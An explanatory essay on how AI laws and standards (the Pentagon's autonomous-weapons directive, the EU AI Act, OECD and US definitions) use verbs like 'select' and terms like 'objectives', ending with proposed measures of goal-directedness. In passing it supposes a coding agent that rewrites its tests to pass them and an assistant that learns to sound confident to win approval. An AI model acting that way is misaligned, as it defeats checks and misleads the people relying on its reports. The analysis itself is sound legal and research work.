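# How legal definitions that say AI "decides", "selects" or "intends" handle goal-directed systems

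## What an agency verb does in a legal definition

Laws about artificial intelligence have to state which machines they cover, and drafters often do this with agency verbs, which are verbs that normally describe a person but that a legal text applies to a machine. A system "decides" on a loan, "selects" a target, "pursues" an objective or "deceives" its evaluators. Drafters have good reasons to use these verbs. "Select" is shorter than any description of sensors and software, and it does not go out of date when the software changes. But courts and lawyers use the same verbs to settle what a person did, meant and is responsible for, and the verbs may keep some of that meaning when drafters apply them to a machine.

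Most of the wording at issue comes from three bodies of law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies directly in every member state, and those that break it can be fined. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

In the United States, federal and state statutes on AI bind anyone they cover, while presidential orders and departmental directives mainly bind the executive branch. Some federal policy is voluntary, including the regime for the most advanced models that an executive order of June 2, 2026 set up, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq.

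The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty, in force since 1983, that restricts particular weapons for the states that have joined it. A group of governmental experts under the treaty has debated lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group's chair has set out possible wording in a non-binding working draft called the rolling text, one version of which is dated June 5, 2026.

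### One definition taken apart

One of the most widely cited definitions built on agency verbs is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive replaced a 2012 version and governs how the American military develops and uses such weapons. Under its glossary, a weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets" with no "further intervention by an operator". The definition has a subject, two verbs, an object and a human-absence clause, which requires a person to be missing, and a legal consequence depends on the whole of it.

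The subject of the directive's definition is a weapon system, which already narrows its scope. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or mines. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argue that readers still picture the subject as the drone or the munition. They would keep the definition's verbs but have the subject include the software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs the drones, because that software can select and engage targets in exactly the directive's sense.

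In the definition, "once activated" presupposes that somebody switches the weapon on. "Can" makes the definition depend on what the weapon is able to do, so it still covers a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, even if the crew prefers the semi-autonomous one.

The glossary defines "target selection" as identifying one target, or one particular group of targets, to engage. It does not define "engage", but its entry for "unintended engagement" treats an engagement as a use of force. The word "targets" implies a human purpose, because a vehicle is a target only in relation to what somebody wants to achieve. Autonomous weapons are usually assumed not to set that purpose. The international lawyer Aurel Sari explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that these weapons match what their sensors detect against a target profile that operators defined beforehand.

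The human-absence clause mostly determines which systems meet the definition. The word "further" implies that a person has already intervened, at the latest by activating the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 text had "human operator" where the new one has only "operator". The deletion changes little, because the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". The Congressional Research Service (2026) observes that the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in targeting decisions, not on the technology's sophistication. Old and fairly simple machines can therefore qualify. Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun in service since 1980, runs from search and detection through threat evaluation to firing without operator input during the sequence, as Sari notes.

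A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is one that its makers intend to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Some homing missiles lock on to a target after launch, with no one watching. They still count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. Two missiles with identical electronics could therefore be classified differently because their users follow different procedures.

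A weapon classed as autonomous needs special approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and from a slightly different group of three before the military fields it. The directive exempts several types, including operator-supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles and other equipment, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no American rule requires a human "in the loop", though officials and commentators often cite one. The directive does require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

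Both the wording and its legal force may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The memorandum also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. A statute would have more legal force than either document. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill on June 10 that would write the review process into law.

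Other definitions have the same structure. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes weapons that "select and engage" targets "without human intervention", dropping the word "further". The CCW chair's text of June 2026 adds a verb, describing systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" when no human operating them intervenes. Each version makes a machine the grammatical subject of a verb that expresses choice.

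### Scope, trigger and authorship

An agency verb can serve three purposes in a legal text. It can set the scope of a law, so that the rules cover only machines that "select". It can trigger a duty for somebody, such as the duty to seek approval. Or it can identify the author of an act, who receives any praise, blame or liability for it.

In the directive, "select" mostly determines when senior review is required, because the review becomes necessary when the machine does the selecting. The verb does little to define the directive's scope, which also includes semi-autonomous weapons. The directive still attributes the use of force to people. Those who authorize, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, and department personnel remain responsible for the use of AI. Whether an engagement went wrong also depends on human intentions,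 since an "unintended engagement" is a use of force against something that commanders or operators did not intend as a target.

On a thin reading, an agency verb only names the function that the machine performs. On a thick reading, it also implies belief, reasons or intention. The directive's glossary, which reduces selection to identification, supports the thin reading, while everyday English favors the thick one. Drawing on the dictionary and writing on decision theory, Sari defines selecting as choosing among alternatives, by some criteria, through a decision to prefer some and set others aside. A sorting machine in a fruit-packing plant meets most of that definition, since it compares apples against a standard and rejects the small ones. The two readings differ on whether it "prefers" the large ones.

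Suppose an operator sends out a drone to find armoured vehicles in a valley, and the drone destroys a farmer's tractor. "The drone selected the tractor" is true on the thin reading, because the software classed the tractor as a match and steered toward it. That reading is enough when the verb sets a law's scope or triggers a requirement. Officials can tell that this kind of drone needed senior approval without deciding whether drones have mental states. The difficulty arises when the same sentence is used to settle who attacked the farmer. If the drone selected the tractor, it seems to follow that the operator did not, and the operator's lawyer could cite the statute's verb in support. This inference relies on the thick reading, which no one has argued for, and it attributes the act to a machine that cannot stand trial instead of to the operator.

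The risk is practical as well as verbal, because the law of armed conflict attaches duties to human choices about targets. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Sari shows that if the machine makes the final identification, it becomes unclear who must perform that duty and when. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate draft would require systems to record target selection data and logic, and commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Such language can describe the machine as "selecting" targets for purposes of review without treating it as the author of the decision. It is less certain that a general phrase is enough to make a particular officer responsible.

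### What it means for a machine to have a goal

Goal-directedness is an observable property that falls between the thin reading, which concerns only function, and the thick reading, which concerns minds. It is the degree to which a system's behaviour is explained by an outcome it tends to bring about, even when circumstances change. People usually test for it by putting an obstacle in the system's way and watching what it does. For example, a dog heading for its dinner will go around a wall that would stop a stone rolling downhill.

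The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard account of why we may speak of an AI system as having goals. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) and earlier essays, he distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we apply the laws of physics to its parts. We take the design stance when we assume that it will work as its makers designed it to, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, then predict that it will do whatever serves those desires given those beliefs. The intentional stance is justified when it predicts well and the other two would take too much work to be practical.

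Dennett held that having beliefs and goals is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great detail. John Searle and other critics replied that this confuses real intentions with behaviour that only looks intentional. Both sides can agree that a machine will keep heading for a certain outcome, which matters to anyone in its way, so a lawmaker can use the stance without settling the dispute.

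A thermostat is the simplest case. One can correctly predict that it will turn on the heating by saying that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" the room is too cold, but describing the switch gives the same prediction with no more effort. The thermostat also has only one response to one measurement, so a lamp beside the sensor will keep the heating off while the room goes cold.

Hardly anyone, by contrast, could predict a chess program's next move by tracing its code, but a good player can often do so by assuming that the program "wants" to win and asking which move would help it win. If its opponent blocks one line of attack, the program finds another. It is flexible only within the game, however, and an ordinary chess program has no move that would stop its opponent from unplugging it.

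A language-model agent is a program in which a text-generating model receives a task in ordinary words, writes commands for a computer to run, reads the results and writes further commands until the task is done. If a command fails, it can try a different tool, look for a password in a file or write a new program, though nobody listed those steps in advance. It can act on anything the computer can reach. Its goal is also harder to identify than the chess program's, because the goal comes partly from the user's instruction and partly from dispositions the model acquired in training, and the two may conflict. In CSIS's similar description of the autonomous drone of the future, people give it a goal and it works out the route, the target and the manner of the strike.

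These are differences of degree, and Dennett saw no sharp line at any point. That is awkward for law, which usually needs a sharp line. We don't yet know whether anyone can measure goal-directedness well enough to draw one.

### Three possible faults

A definition that relies on agency verbs may attribute to a machine agency that it lacks. Phalanx, a naval gun from 1980, fits the Pentagon's definition. This is unobjectionable on the thin reading, but the thick reading would mean that the gun makes choices.

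A definition that uses an agency verb may also miss goal-directedness that a system has. An agent that finds its own way into an enemy's computer network may be far more goal-directed than Phalanx, yet it falls outside the directive because it is a cyberspace capability. Even for weapons the directive covers, "select and engage" describes what the weapon does without an operator, not how persistently or inventively it does it. Other provisions partly make up for this. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or obtain further input from an operator, which in effect limits how far it may pursue its goal. The White House memorandum comes closer to addressing goal-directedness itself. It requires AI for national security to be "steerable", and defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue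 a given set of objectives".

The remaining fault is an accountability gap, meaning a harm for which no person or body can be held answerable under the law as written, though someone would be if a human had done the same thing. If a gunner had looked at the farmer's tractor and fired, a court could ask what the gunner saw and believed. With the drone, the operator may never have seen the tractor, the programmers may never have heard of the valley, and the officials who approved the weapon may have followed every step of the review. The directive's definition does not create this gap. Replacing "select" with "match sensor data to a stored profile" would avoid any suggestion that the drone is a person, but it would not settle who must answer for the tractor.

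## Definitions of an AI system that speak of objectives and inference

Unlike a weapons directive, which can start from a weapon, a general law on AI first has to distinguish AI from other software. Many such laws now use the verb "infer" and the noun "objective" to do this. Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, the version with the widest legal effect, covers a "machine-based system" that "is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The system must also, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment.

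The article's definition only sets the scope of the Act, although its language of objectives, inferences and decisions could also describe a person. Software that doesn't meet the definition is not subject to the rules on AI systems, so a company that wants to avoid those rules will look for an element of the definition that its product lacks.

The wording of Article 3(1) of the AI Act dates from 2024 and still applies. An EU regulation amending the Act entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But a marked-up copy of the amended Act, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to that wording.

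The Act required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to explain the definition. The Commission published the final version of its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* on July 29, 2025. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the best available evidence of how regulators will read it.

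### Autonomy, adaptiveness and inference

The human-absence clause in the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon largely determines which systems qualify, but nearly all software meets the AI Act's autonomy condition. Recital 12, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Commission calls autonomy a necessary condition, but takes it to exclude only systems that people operate manually from start to finish. A program into which somebody types every input still qualifies if it then generates an output that nobody specified exactly. Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, written by lawyers at the firm Linklaters, objects that most programs run by themselves once someone has written them. It gives the example of Microsoft Word, which the lawyers used to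 write the article without Microsoft having to intervene.

Whether a system is adaptive does not affect whether it meets the definition in Article 3(1), which provides only that a system "may" adapt. Recital 12 describes adaptiveness as self-learning that changes a system's behaviour while it is in use, so that the same input may later produce a different result. A model that its developer froze at release can therefore qualify, just as one that keeps learning can.

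That leaves "infers" to separate AI from ordinary software, and the Commission calls the capacity to infer an indispensable condition. Engineers often use "inference" narrowly, for the step in which a finished model turns an input into an output. The Act's phrase is "infers how to generate outputs", which the Commission reads as also covering the earlier phase, when developers build the system. For example, the developers of a spam filter collect emails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and a training procedure uses them to learn which features of an email go with which label. The filter then applies the resulting rule, which nobody wrote by hand, to new mail. Other systems learn from unlabelled data, such as software that groups chemical compounds to find possible drugs. Still others learn by trial and error, such as a robot arm that learns to grasp objects from a reward signal.

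The Commission also counts as AI some systems that do not learn from data. In an early medical expert system, for example, developers encoded what doctors knew and the program derived a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms. This is hard to reconcile with another part of Recital 12, which excludes systems that rest on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Commission answers that an expert system applies logical deduction to new situations, while basic data processing only carries out fixed instructions. The Linklaters lawyers reply that all computer programs use logic. A programmer could write the same medical rules as a deduction engine or as a long chain of "if" statements, and it is doubtful that this choice should determine whether a law applies.

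The word "infer" may lead readers to conclude that anything able to infer must be able to think. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, makes this complaint in Custis, Walker and colleagues' *Lineage Entries*, part of a 2026 handbook in which specialists review legal definitions of AI. She notes that, outside machine learning, dictionaries connect inferring with reasoning, judgement and holding opinions.

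The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, wrote the definition of an AI system that the EU largely copied. The OECD uses "infer" in a much weaker sense than "reason". In its explanation, a network that recognises objects "infers" when it passes an image's pixels through a long formula of additions, multiplications and a few other operations. This weaker sense is enough for Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, because no one's liability depends on whether a system such as a spam filter reasons.

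The Commission defines "decisions" as "conclusions or choices made by a system" and assumes a fully automated process. If recruitment software ranks a candidate first, the ranking is a recommendation when a manager considers it and a decision when the company applies it automatically. This distinction matters under the rules on automated decisions but not under Article 3(1), where any one of the listed outputs is enough.

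### Software that the Commission leaves out

Recital 12 promises to exclude "simpler traditional software systems". The Commission describes four groups that meet this description:

- **Basic data processing.** A database finds every customer who bought a certain product last month, or a dashboard charts sales by region without recommending anything.
- **Aids to mathematical optimisation.** Machine learning speeds up an established calculation, for instance by approximating cloud physics inside a weather simulation or predicting traffic so that a satellite can allocate bandwidth.
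- **Classical heuristics.** A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions by rules that people wrote.
- **Simple prediction.** A program forecasts tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.

The Commission excludes these systems for different reasons. It excludes data processing because of how it works, and simple predictors because a basic statistical rule would perform as well, though it concedes that they may technically count as machine learning. For optimisation, one sign that a system is too basic is that people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years", so age can be a reason for exemption. The Linklaters lawyers find it odd to exclude optimisation when so many AI tools do nothing else.

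The passage on optimisation, which lists linear and logistic regression as traditional methods, could also matter in court. Banks have long used logistic regression to score loan applicants, and the AI Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. A bank might cite the guidelines to argue that its scoring model is not an AI system, although the Commission's examples concern satellites and weather, not people.

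The chess program is the most revealing case because it is plainly goal-directed within its game. A spam filter is much less goal-directed, since it sorts each message once and never tries another way to reach a result. Yet the definition covers the filter and excludes the chess program, because the program did not learn from data. The guidelines are inconsistent on this point, since they list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as inference, and looking ahead through chess moves is a search method. The OECD gives game-playing systems and planning algorithms as examples of AI. As the Commission applies it, Article 3(1) classifies systems mainly by how developers built them, which is a poor guide to how persistently a system pursues an outcome.

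### Objectives and intended purpose

The Act distinguishes a system's objectives from the purpose its maker states for it. The Commission's guidelines define explicit objectives as goals that the developer encodes directly, often as a formula to be maximised or minimised in training. Implicit objectives are goals that nobody stated but that "may be deduced from the behaviour or underlying assumptions of the system". They may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance also deduces goals from behaviour, so the Commission comes close here to treating goal-directedness as a legal concept.

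Article 3(12) defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is the company or other body that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. According to Recital 12, a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. The Commission gives the example of a company's virtual assistant, whose objectives might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. Its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks, as long as the documents are in a certain format and the questions stay within a certain field.

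In that example the intended purpose and the objective are consistent, but they can differ. Suppose that training rewarded the assistant for answers that employees rated highly, and that it learned to sound confident whether or not the documents supported its answers. Its intended purpose would still be to help the department, but judged by its behaviour, its implicit objective would be to win employees' approval.

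Having an objective helps to bring a system under the Act. After that, the provider's duties depend far more on the intended purpose:

| What the Act regulates | How the intended purpose comes in |
|---|---|
| Putting a system into service | Supply for first use for its intended purpose |
| Performance | The system's ability to achieve its intended purpose |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Use that departs from the intended purpose, through predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems |
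| Substantial modification | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or one that alters the intended purpose that the provider had assessed |

Classification as high-risk, which brings the heaviest duties, also depends largely on the use that the provider intends. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) strengthened this link by changing the definition of a safety component, which determines whether certain systems are high-risk. The *Omnibus* explains that the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems meant solely for convenience or better performance. A component can still qualify through its effects, if its failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property.

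It makes sense to rely on the provider's statement because inspectors can read it, customers can act on it, and the provider is accountable for it. No one can yet read a system's learned objectives from a document in the same way. The drawback is that few of these provisions deal directly with a system that pursues an objective other than the stated one. A flattering assistant, for example, does not fit the definition of foreseeable misuse, because its users are following the instructions.

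Other provisions address part of the problem. Annex IV requires the provider of a high-risk system to document what the system is "designed to optimise for", which covers an explicit objective but hardly an implicit one. A "serious incident" includes any malfunction that leads to a death or other grave harm, whatever the provider intended. The ban on manipulative AI uses the word "objective" differently and raises separate questions about intention.

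The Digital Omnibus also contains a model for a different kind of duty. Its new ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent applies if the provider intends the system for that use, or if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not put adequate safeguards in place. The second condition depends on what the system predictably does, so a provider cannot avoid it by stating a harmless purpose. Drafters could use the same test for learned objectives, provided that someone can show the behaviour is foreseeable and reproducible.

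### Why the OECD dropped "human-defined"

The EU's phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" replaced wording that said humans define the objectives. In May 2019 the OECD's members agreed that an AI system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". They revised the text in November 2023, while the AI Act was in its last stage of negotiation. The EU had been following the 2019 version and was waiting to adopt the new one, according to Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation*.

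The EU definition does not copy the OECD's exactly. The OECD had changed the phrase "operate with varying levels" of autonomy because it might suggest that a single system's autonomy rises and falls. The OECD now states in a separate sentence that different AI systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness. The EU kept the older phrase inside its definition, so a general remark about AI became a condition that each system has to meet under EU law.

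As for the objectives, the OECD wanted to reflect a scientific consensus that they can be implicit, including when a system "is capable of learning new objectives". It later published an explanatory memorandum on the definition. A summary of that memorandum, the OECD's *What is AI?*, distinguishes four situations, which may overlap in one system:

- The developer encodes the objective, as in a program that plays a game to win.
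- The objective lies behind a set of rules. A driving system with the rule "stop at a red light" serves safety and obedience to the law, though neither aim appears in its code.
- The objective comes in with the training data. A language model learns to imitate human writing, and its engineers "may not know what objectives are implicit in the data".
- The system learns its objective over time, for example by narrowing down what an individual user likes.

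The word "implicit" in Article 3(1) covers two almost opposite cases. The driving system's designers know its aim, but the aim does not appear in the software. The language model's behaviour shows an aim that its designers may not know about. Article 3(1) treats the two cases alike, although only the language model raises the concern about goals that nobody chose.

Mitchell suggests that "implicit objectives" could instead be the steps a system sets itself to reach a goal that a person defined. For example, a robot asked for a sandwich may set itself the steps of fetching bread and cutting it. But Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher, adds that the term may refer to something else entirely and that it is "not at all clear", so a compliance officer is unlikely to understand it any better.

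Mitchell's larger objection is that the revision removes human developers from the definition and makes AI sound like something that exists apart from them. In the memorandum, however, the OECD maintains that the setting of objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who began the development process, although some systems form their own sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems. The OECD also deliberately left liability out of the definition because, in its view, responsibility ultimately rests with humans. These statements would count against a lawyer who argued that the 2023 revision shifted responsibility to machines. But they are in the explanatory material, and legislators in many places have copied only the definition.

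### American definitions

Congress first defined AI in law in 2018, as Garcia and Tursman recount in the same handbook as Mitchell. Section 238(g) of the defence act for fiscal year 2019 gives five definitions, and a system needs to meet only one. Several compare machines with people. One covers systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action", and another systems "designed to think or act like a human". The last covers systems "designed to act rationally", including a software agent or robot that "achieves goals" by perceiving, planning, reasoning, deciding and acting.

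Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, traces the last alternative to the textbook tradition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a rational agent does whatever can be expected to bring about the best outcome by some given measure. This requires fairly little, despite how "rationally" sounds, but it comes nearer to goal-directedness than anything in Article 3(1). The chess program that the Commission excludes would easily satisfy it. The word "designed" is a weak point, because a system may come to pursue a goal through training without anyone designing it to. In practice, another of the alternatives would almost certainly cover such a system, since it includes anything that learns from data and improves.

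Dalton objects that the alternatives cover too much. They set no threshold for "significant human oversight" and could include basic statistics, which lets suppliers present ordinary software as AI to win funding. This fault is tolerable when the definition is used to decide which projects the Pentagon should coordinate, but more serious when it triggers duties. In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) proposed adding a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the same section. It defines AGI by performance, as systems that match or exceed human experts across many fields, and does not change the five alternatives.

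A second federal definition, in title 15 of the U.S. Code (2024), comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It repeats the OECD's 2019 wording, including "human-defined objectives". Congress has not followed the OECD's revision. The phrase remains in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, a copy of the section that cites legislation as recent as Public Law 119-102. In *Lineage Entries*, Nathan Walker, a specialist in AI ethics and law, counts six executive orders by Presidents Biden and Trump that use this definition. He praises Congress for removing "anthropomorphic phrases" such as "acts like a human". The removal was incomplete, since AI systems "perceive" environments and "formulate options" in the newer text.

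Several states adopted the OECD's revised wording. California's 2024 general definition and the one in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 both refer to explicit or implicit objectives and to inferring outputs from inputs. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 did the same, but the state has since abandoned the approach. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

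The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology", which it defines as technology that processes personal data and computes output "used to make, guide, or assist a decision, judgment, or determination concerning an individual". The definition leaves out objectives, inference and autonomy. To exclude ordinary software, the legislature listed calculators, firewalls, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning.

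For example, a lender might use a program that scores applicants by a fixed table of points. The Commission would probably call the program basic data processing and leave it outside the AI Act. Colorado law covers it if the score materially influences who gets a loan. That makes sense from the applicant's side, because a refusal does the same harm whether or not the software learned from data.

Technical standards add two more versions of the definition. In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted the OECD's 2019 definition for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but referred to "a given set of objectives", dropping "human-defined" about ten months before the OECD did. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, from 2022, kept "human-defined".

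| Text | Whose objectives? | What it provides on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | Levels vary |
| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Levels vary between systems |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | A condition, with varying levels |
| Section 238(g), 2018 | The system "achieves goals" (one alternative of five) | No significant human oversight (part of another alternative) |
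| Title 15, U.S. Code | Human-defined | Nothing |
| Colorado, 2026 | No mention | Nothing |
| NIST, 2023 | "A given set" | Levels vary |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | Human-defined | A separate definition: the system can change its own goal or domain of use |

The ISO standard defines an AI system by objectives that humans set, but it defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve "its goals". Under the standard, a system is "autonomous" only if it can change its goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. Phalanx, the naval gun that the Pentagon's definition treats as an autonomous weapon, cannot do that. A spam filter cannot either, although it has all the autonomy that the AI Act requires. An engineer who works from the standard and a lawyer who works from the Act could therefore disagree about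 whether a product is autonomous even if they agree on all the facts about it.

### Goals that nobody chose

If developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of automatic tests, the agent might learn to get the tests passed by any available means, including rewriting them. No human defined that objective, which raises the question of whether the agent falls outside the federal definition in title 15.

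Walker thinks the phrase is out of date, because developers increasingly design agents to "define their own intentions", and warns that the definition could be misread as excluding some systems. Christine Custis, who reviews the 2019 OECD text in the same collection, gives the example of Constitutional AI. In this method, from the AI company Anthropic, AI models supervise another model's training under principles that people wrote. Custis suggests that these principles are at least one level more abstract than objectives. If so, perhaps no person defined the objectives themselves.

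This is a weak argument for excluding the coding agent. The statute covers a system that "can" make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The agent can do so, since it writes programs on request, and the text doesn't require all of its objectives to come from humans. Its developers also defined the reward that led to the unwanted goal, so the OECD's point about tracing objectives back to a person applies. A court would also be reluctant to hold that Congress had defined artificial intelligence in a way that excludes its most capable examples. The case would be harder if another AI system had set the objectives, though a person would still have started the process.

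The phrase could do more harm if drafters used it in a legal duty instead of a definition. If a rule made a company responsible for decisions that its system takes "for human-defined objectives", the company could admit that its agent was AI and still argue that the rewritten tests served the agent's own objective. Walker's proposed amendment, "direct or indirect human-defined objectives", would make that defence much harder and would also meet Mitchell's wish to keep people in view.

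The opposite complaint, that "implicit objectives" is too broad to distinguish one system from another, is correct. If an observer may deduce an objective from behaviour, a thermostat has the objective of keeping a room warm and a calculator has the objective of giving the right answer. The Commission's own exclusions support the complaint. It excludes databases, chess programs and weather averages for their limited capacity to learn, reason or model, or for their simple performance, and never for lacking an objective.

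The OECD's definition has to rely on the word "infers" to separate AI from other software, and the word does this only loosely. Mitchell argues that the definition covers traditional weather forecasting, which few people call AI, but does not fit rule-based programs that people do call AI, such as the early chatbot ELIZA. The OECD itself accepts that AI and other software lie on a continuum, with no clear line between them.

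The looseness of these definitions matters less than it might, because later provisions limit which systems face requirements. The Linklaters lawyers conclude in their Conventus Law article that the unclear boundary has little practical importance, since the Act's main duties apply to a few categories whose technology will usually be AI on any reading. The Commission similarly observes that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. Garcia, drawing lessons from the whole handbook, goes further and argues that terms such as "deployer" and "consequential decision" often do more than the definition of AI to determine what a law covers. Garcia also suggests that a law aimed at discrimination or unsafe products may not need to define AI at all.

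Because the AI Act's definition covers "explicit or implicit" objectives, a provider cannot escape the Act by showing that it never gave its system the goal the system pursued. But the phrase applies equally to a spam filter and to an agent that rewrites its own tests, so a regulator who wants to treat the agent more strictly has to find grounds elsewhere in the Act.

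## Whether goal-directedness can be measured well enough for a legal test

If officials could measure goal-directedness, a statute could reserve its strictest duties for systems above a certain level, which might include the agent that rewrites its own tests but not the spam filter. Researchers have proposed measures since at least 2018, often building on Dennett's intentional stance. These measures produce clear results for imaginary mice in small mazes but much less clear results for language models. There is little evidence so far that a company and its regulator would get the same number.

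### Testing whether a system would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the most direct proposal. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would have behaved differently if its actions had affected the world differently. This definition separates aiming at an outcome from producing it by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adjust if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would pick another price if its customers became more sensitive to cost.

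To apply the definition, an experimenter intervenes by changing one part of the situation and watching what else changes. In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can step left or right. The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. A mouse that steps right may be after the cheese, or it may step right wherever the cheese is. To find out which, the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left, gives the mouse enough trials to learn of the change, and sees whether it starts stepping left.

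Another intervention tests whether the mouse wants to reach a particular square for its own sake. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, a mouse that wanted the cheese on the right would step left. But if where it landed no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that it had wanted to reach the square only to get the cheese.

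The thermostat fails this test because it would keep turning the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) the same way. The policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, is fixed once training ends and generally won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

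That result helps a lawyer trace a machine's goals back to a company, but it doesn't help a regulator rank products. A dangerous system with a fixed policy may not count as an agent if the regulator leaves out the design process, but almost every engineered product counts if the regulator includes it. Kenton and colleagues also prove that their procedure finds the right agents only under demanding assumptions, including that every agent chooses the best available policy and can respond to each change the experimenter makes.

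### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The causal test sorts systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The evaluator names a goal and works out how a system with that goal would behave at each level of success, from the worst possible to the best. The evaluator assumes nothing about the system beyond that level of success, so the predicted behaviour is otherwise as random as possible, which is what "maximum entropy" refers to. The score is the advantage of the best-fitting prediction over blind chance:

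MEG = max over q of E[ Σ ( ln q(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here *a* is the action the system takes, *s* is what it observes beforehand, and *n* is the number of actions open to it. q(a | s) is the probability that the goal-based prediction assigns to that action. The sum covers all the system's decisions, E is the average over its actual behaviour, and the maximum selects the level of success that fits best. The result is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

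Suppose a mouse on dry ground can go left or right, and an evaluator is testing whether its goal is cheese. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, the best goal-based prediction gives that action a probability of 0.9. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325. If each direction is given a probability of 0.5 instead, the average is ln 0.5, or about −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 nats.

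| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

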